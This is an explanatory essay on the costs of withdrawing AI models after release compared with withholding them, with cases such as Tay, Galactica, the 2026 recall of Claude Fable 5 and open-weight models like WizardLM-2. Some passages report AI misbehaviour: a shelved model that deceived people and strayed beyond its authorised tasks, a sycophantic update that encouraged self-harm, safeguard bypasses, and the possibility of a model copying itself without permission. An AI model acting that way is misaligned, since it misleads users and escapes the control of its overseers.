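# Why withdrawing an AI capability after deployment is harder than never releasing it

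## What does it mean to withdraw an AI capability, and in what sense is it harder?

Withdrawing an AI capability means restricting, after release, who can use it or what they can do with it. A company might switch off a chatbot, ban some of its customers, or remove one feature. It could instead have never released the capability. Either choice can leave the public without it, but the two can differ considerably in their drawbacks and in whether they work.

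### Models, capabilities and access

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer obtains through training. A capability is something an AI system can do for its users, such as translating a contract or finding a bug in code. Several models may offer the same capability, so when a company removes one of them, users may lose very little because they can switch to another.

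Releasing a model also does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes the parts of a system available, from access, which includes the hardware, money and skill needed to use them. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download. Running it on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the server. People who can't afford this have to rely on a company that runs the model for them and can stop doing so.

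How hard a model is to withdraw depends mainly on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests through an app or through an API, the channel by which one program calls another. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anybody. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access and DeepSeek's R1 as an example of open weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) makes finer distinctions, with six levels from fully closed to fully open.

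The provider of a hosted model can change it for everybody at once or turn it off, but nobody can revoke a model file that other people have already copied. The researcher Toby Shevlane based a policy idea called structured access on the hosted provider's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as the developer offering capabilities only through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

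Withdrawal can mean routinely retiring an older model, usually with notice and a successor, or recalling a released model because someone has judged it unsafe or unlawful. The EU's AI Act defines these terms differently. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, "recall" means getting a system back from the organisations that already have it, or disabling it for them, and "withdrawal" means only preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request either step, or a restriction, from the provider of a general-purpose model.

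### Five kinds of withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a hosted model after release. Its examples are mostly hypothetical.

- Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or does the reverse and keeps the service going only for an approved list. If someone is working with the model to design a pathogen, the first step may be as simple as closing that account.
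- Limits on frequency. The developer caps how many requests a user can make in an hour, say. In one scenario a company raises its cap, and users find that they can now run autonomous agents that used to stall after a few minutes. Journalists then discover such agents at work in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings a cap back for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers such as emergency services.
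- Limits on features. The developer filters out anything that looks like malware or a viral genome, or stops customers from fine-tuning the model (retraining it on their own data), or shortens the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.
- Limits on uses. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, and penalises customers who break the rule. For this it has to know who its customers are.
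- Shutdown. The developer takes the model off the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys it. In another scenario a company removes its model for everyone because users of a leaked rival model are getting past its filters faster than it can repair them. It considers keeping the approved customers and decides against it, since attackers could break into those accounts.

A developer can combine these measures. The narrower ones are meant to spare users who have done nothing wrong, but they do not always succeed. O'Brien and colleagues note that shortening the context window makes every prompt above the new length fail. For a law firm that feeds the model whole contracts, this limit on features may have the same effect as shutting the model down.

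### Three senses of "harder"

The claim that withdrawal is harder than never releasing may mean that withdrawal is impossible. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy but not the copies other people hold. Withdrawing access to a hosted model can also come too late. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a user has already obtained a pathogen design and shared it, closing the account no longer contains that incident, though tighter limits may prevent the next one.

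Or the claim may be that withdrawal is possible but does more harm than never releasing the model, because customers can come to depend on a released model. By the time a provider wants to switch off a hosted model, other companies may have built products on it, and those products will break. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic damage.

Finally, withdrawal is harder because developers and governments may leave a model in place even when removing it would be right. A company that pulls a model loses revenue and may owe refunds, and some customers will leave for a competitor that took less care. If its contracts do not reserve the right to cut the service, it may also face legal claims. But much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently bear only part of the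 potential cost of the risks they create.

A company may keep a risky model running because it has correctly judged that removing the model would do more damage than keeping it, or because it wants to protect its income. These reasons look the same from outside, and how rarely companies withdraw models does not show which one applies.

### A simple account of the difference

Let B be the benefit that the capability would bring from the day of the decision onward, and H the harm it would do over the same period. H should include only the harm that the model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, which is called marginal risk.

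A developer that never releases the model forgoes B and avoids H. A developer that withdraws it later also forgoes B, meaning the benefit that was still to come, and then three further things happen. Users have to find a substitute, move their work over and relearn skills they had let go, which is the switching cost S. They may also feel the removal as a loss, over and above the benefit and the effort they are out; call that L. And some share k of the harm continues regardless. The net gain from each choice, compared with leaving the model on the market, is then:

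- never releasing: H − B
- withdrawing: (1 − k)H − B − S − L

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the asymmetry, S + L + kH. Benefits and harms from before the withdrawal are excluded because no decision can change them now. The comparison holds B and H equal on both sides to isolate the effect of having released the capability.

Suppose B is 100, H is 130, S is 15 and L is 10, and a tenth of the harm remains after withdrawal. Never releasing the model gains 30. Withdrawing it after release prevents 117 units of harm but loses 125 (B + S + L), a net loss of 8. The developer should never have released this model, but shutting it down after release makes matters worse. A narrower restriction that removed much of the harm and kept most of the benefit might still be worthwhile.

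Any of the three terms can be close to zero. S is small when a close substitute exists or when nobody has built much on the model. L is small when users have not had time to get used to it. For a hosted model whose weights have never left the provider's computers, k may also be small if the harm comes from continued use rather than from something users have already obtained. If all three are small, the asymmetry nearly disappears. With open weights, k can approach 1, but the account then needs a correction because the copies that prolong the harm also preserve some of the benefit, so withdrawal forgoes less than B.

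Economists dispute whether L belongs in the sum. The term rests on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People judge what they have against a reference point, and a release moves that point, so a person who has used a model for a year compares its absence with having it. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, describe it as unresolved whether such comparisons are a bias or a genuine preference that should count towards welfare. In the published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) still make the answer depend on that judgement. L counts in full if the felt loss is a genuine preference and drops out if it is a bias, though the bias may still lead people into choices that leave them worse off, such as paying too much to keep what they have.

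In the example above, leaving out L turns the net loss of 8 from withdrawal into a net gain of 2. Reck and Seibold apply their analysis to the ages at which German workers retire, so it gives no estimate of L for an AI model. Whether or not a felt loss counts as a cost, users who feel one complain, and complaints make a company hesitate. A sceptic can therefore leave L out of the costs and still expect it to explain why some warranted withdrawals never happen.

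### Tay and Galactica

Two early cases show how easy withdrawal can be. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of the bot's toxic output. In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and removed it three days later. VentureBeat, in *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), attributed the removal to an outcry over text that sounded plausible but was wrong. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company wanted to make sure the demo did not mislead people into using it, and that Galactica was never meant to be a product.

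O'Brien and colleagues say both models were easy to shut down because neither had been around long enough for other software to depend on it, so S was close to zero and L probably was too. That is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence, and both models also had rather little B to lose, since one was a chatbot that became abusive and the other was a science tool that fabricated scientific information.

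Galactica also shows that a withdrawal may remove very little. The team paused the demo but kept the models available to researchers, according to the statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still offers the largest version for download and shows 701 downloads in a month. The capability didn't go away either. Two weeks after the demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up and, according to VentureBeat, had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

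In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected later withdrawals to be harder. They argued that dependence would grow as more people adopted models and used them for more sensitive purposes, and that customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would then press developers harder to leave the models alone. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model at all, and urged developers to prepare for withdrawals in advance. Their forecast was based on incentives, and they had only brief, early shutdowns to compare it with. The recall of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and the fight over OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o provide better tests.

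### The costs of never releasing

But a developer that never releases a model gives up all of B, which can be large. Bengio and colleagues cite uses of general-purpose AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, and describe how people adapt open-weight models to languages that large companies serve badly. These losses are easy to overlook because people who would have gained from an unreleased model do not know what they missed, whereas users who lose a model they rely on can say exactly what they miss. The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that little was lost, and a developer or regulator who goes by complaints will tend to withhold too much and withdraw too little.

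An unreleased model can also do harm. The developer still has the weights and may be using the model internally. Closed models are attractive to thieves, from amateur hackers to states. Bengio and colleagues note that a thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the commercial or legal pressures that restrain a legitimate company. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. O'Brien and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that a model could copy itself to other data centres without permission, which would not require a public release.

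So withholding a model avoids most of H at best, and kH should include only the harm that remains after a withdrawal beyond what the same model would have caused if it had never been released. To avoid all of H, a developer would have to delete the model while it still held the only copy, or not train it.

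## What happened when one released model was pulled and others were held back?

In June 2026 Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Three days later it cut off every customer to comply with a US government order, and the model did not return until 1 July. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-5.6 Sol from most customers for part of that summer, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. These cases give some idea of how large S + L + kH, the extra cost of withdrawing a model, was in practice.

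### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

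Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to bypass the safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the government's intervention back to a call on Thursday 11 June between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. The call was about something else, but Jassy brought up the bypass, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models.

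The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The government treats giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by 10pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

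Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5 had by then been off for more than 18 days, roughly five times as long as it had been on.

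### The dispute over the recall

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that he had declined. Sacks said they then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

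Anthropic's supporters dispute parts of this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports an unnamed senior official's complaint that the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic says in the same article that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two accounts are partly compatible. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so Anthropic probably did decline to pull the model, but it is unclear whether it also declined to fix it.

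Anthropic had been just as unwilling to hold the model back before the launch. According to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac, the administration had earlier tried to stop the release and failed. Because the company refused officials both before and after the launch, its refusal in June is weak evidence that releasing a model makes a developer more reluctant to give it up.

The administration did have a serious worry. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same underlying abilities. If friendly researchers could get past those safeguards within days, a hostile group might find a more serious flaw and keep it secret. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition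 should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had said at launch that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and its own aim was to make any bypass either narrow or very expensive to find. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", no company could release a new frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubted that existing law allowed the order, and told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

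Other motives may have played a part. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them unless autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were excluded. Some observers therefore saw the recall as punishment, which Sacks denied. Semafor also reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. If this suspicion was the real reason for the recall, the argument about safeguards was partly irrelevant, because someone who copies a model by collecting its outputs does not need to get past the safeguards in the same way.

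The best-organised objection came from cybersecurity professionals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. The letter had more than 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and 126 when the trade publication SC Media reported on it in the following days. Those 126 included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories argued that the order took good tools from defenders while attackers could keep using others, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

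The letter had critics even among opponents of the recall. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who was against the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He had a point, because the signatories complained that the government had taken away the best models but also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models do this about as well, defenders and attackers both lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. The two claims are consistent only if Fable 5 was better than its rivals at ordinary defensive work and the bypass gave attackers nothing special.

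### How much risk did the recall remove?

Anthropic later tested that second condition by checking whether less capable models could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all could. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker might exploit the flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch it off.

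The recall could prevent harm equal to h + pW, where h is the harm from the reported bypass, p is the chance that somebody finds a much wider one while the model is available, and W is the harm that would follow. As before, h and W include only harm beyond what existing tools make possible. Anthropic's tests put h close to zero, because anyone cut off from Fable 5 could get the same result elsewhere. The case for the recall then depends on pW.

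W could be large, since Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at hacking than nearly all human experts. So most of the disagreement is about p. Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Given that evidence, one more narrow bypass should not raise p by much. But the company thinks somebody will probably find a universal bypass eventually, so p was never zero.

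Fox Business gives a far more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would make p equal to 1. But Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming to have got Fable 5 to find every security bug in a large program. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic and those signatories who wanted the model back have an obvious interest here, but their account is specific enough for others to check, unlike the Fox Business version.

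An official who was unsure on 12 June could reasonably have wanted a pause of a day or two while experts checked, because a hosted model can be restored but a serious attack can't be undone. Justifying an 18-day shutdown requires a larger p than this evidence supports. The way the dispute ended also suggests this. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the one reported technique, which does very little to reduce the chance that somebody finds a different one. Either officials had come to think p was small, or they accepted Anthropic's promises about the future instead of requiring a lower risk now.

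### The terms of the return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained at launch that the safeguards were too broad, so the recall made that problem worse and left them with a somewhat less useful model than before.

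If Anthropic's own tests are right, the technique gives attackers nothing new, and it is hardly worth blocking when doing so hinders programmers who have done nothing wrong. The classifier makes more sense as a concession made to get the model back, or as a slightly wider safety margin in case the tests missed something. Either way, some of the disruption from the recall continued after 1 July.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The settlement fell well short of officials' reported demands. Herrera and Nolan had cited press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass,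 which many security experts consider impossible.

The company is also drafting a common way to judge how serious a bypass is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
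- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The first of these is the same idea as marginal risk. The June bypass would have scored low on it by Anthropic's figures, so a rule of this kind might have kept Fable 5 online. But a developer with a product on the market is not the ideal judge of that risk. This makes the promise of early access for government testers more important, because officials could form their own view before there are any customers who could lose access.

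### What the recall cost Anthropic

At the time, Herrera and Nolan described the export controls as an existential threat to Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to go public. Fortune (2026) reported an analyst's concern that rivals such as OpenAI might hesitate to release their next models and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected a delay mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose that the government could switch off its top product at short notice.

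Anthropic had to disclose the June restrictions to investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus for the share sale, says the company listed them among the risks to its business. Anthropic warned that similar actions could follow and could do "significant reputational harm" however they ended. The report contains no figure for lost sales. The delay that FutureSearch feared did not happen. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* called the offering the largest on record.

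The sales figures do not reveal much either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took them from an amended version of the prospectus, known as an S-1:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $11.6 billion | about 144% | Released 9 June, off from 12 June |
| July to September | $17 billion | about 47% | Available from 1 July |

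Although nearly all of the recall fell in the quarter with the faster growth, it may still have been expensive. A loss of $300 million would have been less than 3% of that quarter's revenue, too little to notice in a total that had more than doubled in three months. Most of Anthropic's income in June must have come from older models, which stayed available. The recall cost the company the sales that Fable 5 would have added, and after only three days there was hardly any record from which to estimate them.

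Growth slowed after the model came back. Price cuts and other factors seem to explain this better than a loss of customer confidence, though that is also possible. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter to disappointing Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly the season. He also mentions Anthropic's terms for keeping customers' data. The company stores data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and it admitted on 12 June that the rule carried "real costs" with customers. The rule dates from the launch, so it would have lost Anthropic business even if the government had not intervened.

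The recall burdened customers in ways that don't appear in Anthropic's accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people using AI on their behalf. A study of software developers during the suspension provides more direct evidence of what users lost than the protests do. The officials who ordered the recall bore none of these burdens, whereas a company that pulls its own model gives up revenue. The speed of the shutdown is therefore poor evidence that companies will act as quickly on their own.

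### The models that were held back

The US government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, and in July it opened the family more widely. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped a release planned for October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

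Anthropic had also held back a model, Mythos. In April 2026 it introduced Mythos to 12 US technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more software companies. It did not offer the public a model of that class until Fable 5 came out two months later.

| Model | Stage when restricted | Who decided | How long it lasted | What most people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | On general sale for three days | US government, then Anthropic for all users | 12 June to 1 July | Claude Opus 4.8 |
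| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited from its introduction | Anthropic, in consultation with US agencies | About two months, until Fable 5 | Earlier Claude models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited before general release | US government and OpenAI | From June to July | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not yet released | OpenAI | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | GPT-6 Astra |

These cases are not matched, because the companies differ and so do the reasons: an outsider's report of a bypass, a government preview, and a failed internal test. A government that held a grudge, if it did, may also behave differently from a safety team. The comparison's greatest weakness is that people had used Fable 5 for only three days. Few could have built much on it or let other skills lapse, so S was probably small, and L had little time to grow. If the recall looks only slightly worse than the delays, that may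 be because it came so early, and a recall after a year might look quite different.

The recall differed from the delays more clearly in how much time the developer had to prepare than in how long the restriction lasted. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and work on a later model while its customers carried on as before. Anthropic had less than five hours between the written order and the shutdown of Fable 5, and then had to negotiate and build a new classifier while its customers waited. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, while the public waited about two months for a Mythos-class model and never got Astra. In each case, people still had a fairly recent model from the same company.

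The objections also differed. Anthropic had to apologise to its customers for the disruption, and critics of the recall could point to a product that had worked on Friday afternoon and was gone by the evening. Most people who wanted Sol or Astra were waiting for an upgrade, and nothing they relied on stopped working. It is hard to estimate how much the two delays cost OpenAI in sales, because that depends on how many customers would have paid more for the new models or went to a competitor in the meantime.

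Yet most of the public argument about Fable 5 was not about interrupted work. Stamos and his co-signatories wrote about national defence, market uncertainty and America's lead in AI. Other critics of the order asked why the government would ban British users from an American model while favouring the sale of advanced chips to China, or whether Chinese-born researchers would now go home. A sudden government order on the eve of the launch would have provoked much of the same criticism. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues regretted never getting to use Fable 5. Those colleagues lost the benefit B, as they would have if Anthropic had never released the model.

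Holding Mythos back also led to loud demands for access. Most people who go without an unreleased model don't know what they are missing, but foreign governments and businesses had heard what Mythos could do and wanted it to secure their own software. Korman made a related complaint about the open letter, that most defenders would still be shut out of Mythos even if the government gave the signatories everything they asked for.

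Access to Mythos was easier to adjust because it had few users. Some weeks before the recall, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly, without having to disrupt anyone else's access. The recall took both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, but some US users got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5 back. The government could approve a list of known organisations for Mythos, which it could not do for Fable's users.

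## Why can published model weights not be taken back?

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening and back on in July because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better one but could not make anyone switch.

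*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls the release of model weights one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so its agreement counts for more than a critic's would.

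### How copies outlast a removal

Model weights are ordinary computer files. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting its developer, who cannot tell how many copies exist or what people do with them. Deleting the original page stops downloads from that page but does not affect copies already made.

Some people who have a copy upload it again, under another account or on another site. Others publish altered versions, which they may have fine-tuned, merged with a second model, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop. The altered files no longer match the originals and often have new names, so a site that looks only for exact duplicates will miss them.

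10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, that somebody deliberately modified to remove their trained refusal of harmful requests. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies of these models, or about 2.4 per original. Some are copied far more than average, and other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of a single producer's 192 models. Removing one original therefore leaves its copies and the other models working.

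If there are ten public copies and each removal request has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred copies, it is about 0.003%. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because they treat each removal as independent, when one hosting site may hold most of the copies and can delete them together. But people can start copying again from a single remaining copy.

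Even if every public copy disappeared, private copies would remain on laptops, company servers and backup drives. Web searches can't find these, and their owners can upload them again years later.

The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anybody will install its update. Some users will not hear about the fix, others will put it off because it might break something, and those who benefit from the flaw have a reason to keep the old version. Products that companies have built on the model will have the flaw too.

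### Two withdrawals by Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded it in the meantime and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

OctoAI, a company that rents out access to models, had also launched WizardLM-2 quickly. According to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI kept offering it as an "experimental" model under a different name, so people without the hardware to run WizardLM-2 could still use it days after the withdrawal.

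Microsoft had missed a test but had not found the model dangerous, so the surviving copies may have done little harm. WizardLM-2 was also a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had been deleted, anyone could still have downloaded Mixtral and fine-tuned it again.

The second case involved actual misuse. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech for up to four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. Volunteers had set up a backup the day before, and others had put the weights back on Hugging Face. By 6 September the backup's maintainers were promising fine-tuning code, which would make the unofficial version more capable than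 the official one. In December Microsoft published a smaller speech model in the same series.

Both models survived because enough people wanted them. These cases suggest that removal is least likely to work on the models people want most, including those they want for bad reasons. They do not prove that every removal fails, because a model that nobody had copied would disappear without making the news.

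### What a licence can and cannot revoke

Microsoft could not revoke even the legal right to use WizardLM-2, because it had chosen the Apache License 2.0 for the model. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* grants every user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Google's *Apache License 2.0*, on its pages for the Gemma open-weight models, has the same wording.

Some open licences end under certain conditions. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, explain that Apache's patent licence ends if the user files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes the user's own patents. The GPL v3 ends automatically if a user breaks its terms and doesn't fix the breach in the time allowed. Neither licence lets a developer withdraw permission from a user who has kept to the terms, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

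Gagnon and colleagues propose a licence that would let a developer order all users to stop using a model, move to a newer version or accept new restrictions. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. In their example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movement to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance, to recognise people by how they walk. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to stop.

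Gagnon and colleagues accept that there is no "kill switch" behind such an order. Sites like GitHub have no effective way to push a change of licence to copies that people have already made, and the notice may never get past an intermediate version that its owner has abandoned. A company with lawyers would probably obey once it received the notice, since it could otherwise be sued, but somebody using the model anonymously for fraud would not.

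This can make termination a net loss. The earlier account of withdrawal needs another term, b, for the share of the benefit that survives. The net gain from withdrawing an open-weight model is then (1 − k)H − (1 − b)B − S − L. The invented figures are the same as before, with a benefit B of 100, a harm H of 130, a switching cost S of 15 and a felt loss L of 10. If most businesses obey the order and most criminals ignore it, b might be 0.4 and k 0.9. Termination then prevents 13 units of harm and destroys 60 of benefit, before counting S and L. But if most of the harm comes from businesses, as in the surveillance example, k might be 0.3. Termination then prevents 91 units of harm, and the net gain is 6.

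There is little evidence on how well developers can enforce their terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. Some developers use responsible-AI licences, which ban specific harmful uses. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that courts have not rigorously tested these licences and that they can create a "false sense of security". Tse and colleagues add that the restrictions are often missing from modified versions that people upload. A right to terminate a licence is useful against a known company that a court can reach, and gives a hosting site a clearer reason to act.

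### What removal from a hosting site can still do

The licence also affects takedowns. In the United States, a hosting site can avoid liability for copyright infringement by removing material after a complaint. But the Apache licence allowed people to re-upload WizardLM-2 as long as they kept to its terms, so Microsoft had no copyright complaint to make against those who did. Gagnon and colleagues found no equally clear legal standard for AI models that are harmful but don't infringe copyright. A site can still delete a model for breaking its own rules, and this does more good than one would expect from the number of surviving copies.

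Bengio and colleagues describe removal by sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy. Figures from 10a Labs support this. Among 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, 43% mention Ollama, a tool and model library that lets a developer install a model with one command, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of such applications also grew more with the ease of installing models than with the number of models available. If many developers use whatever is easiest to install, removing a model from the most convenient sources will stop some of them.

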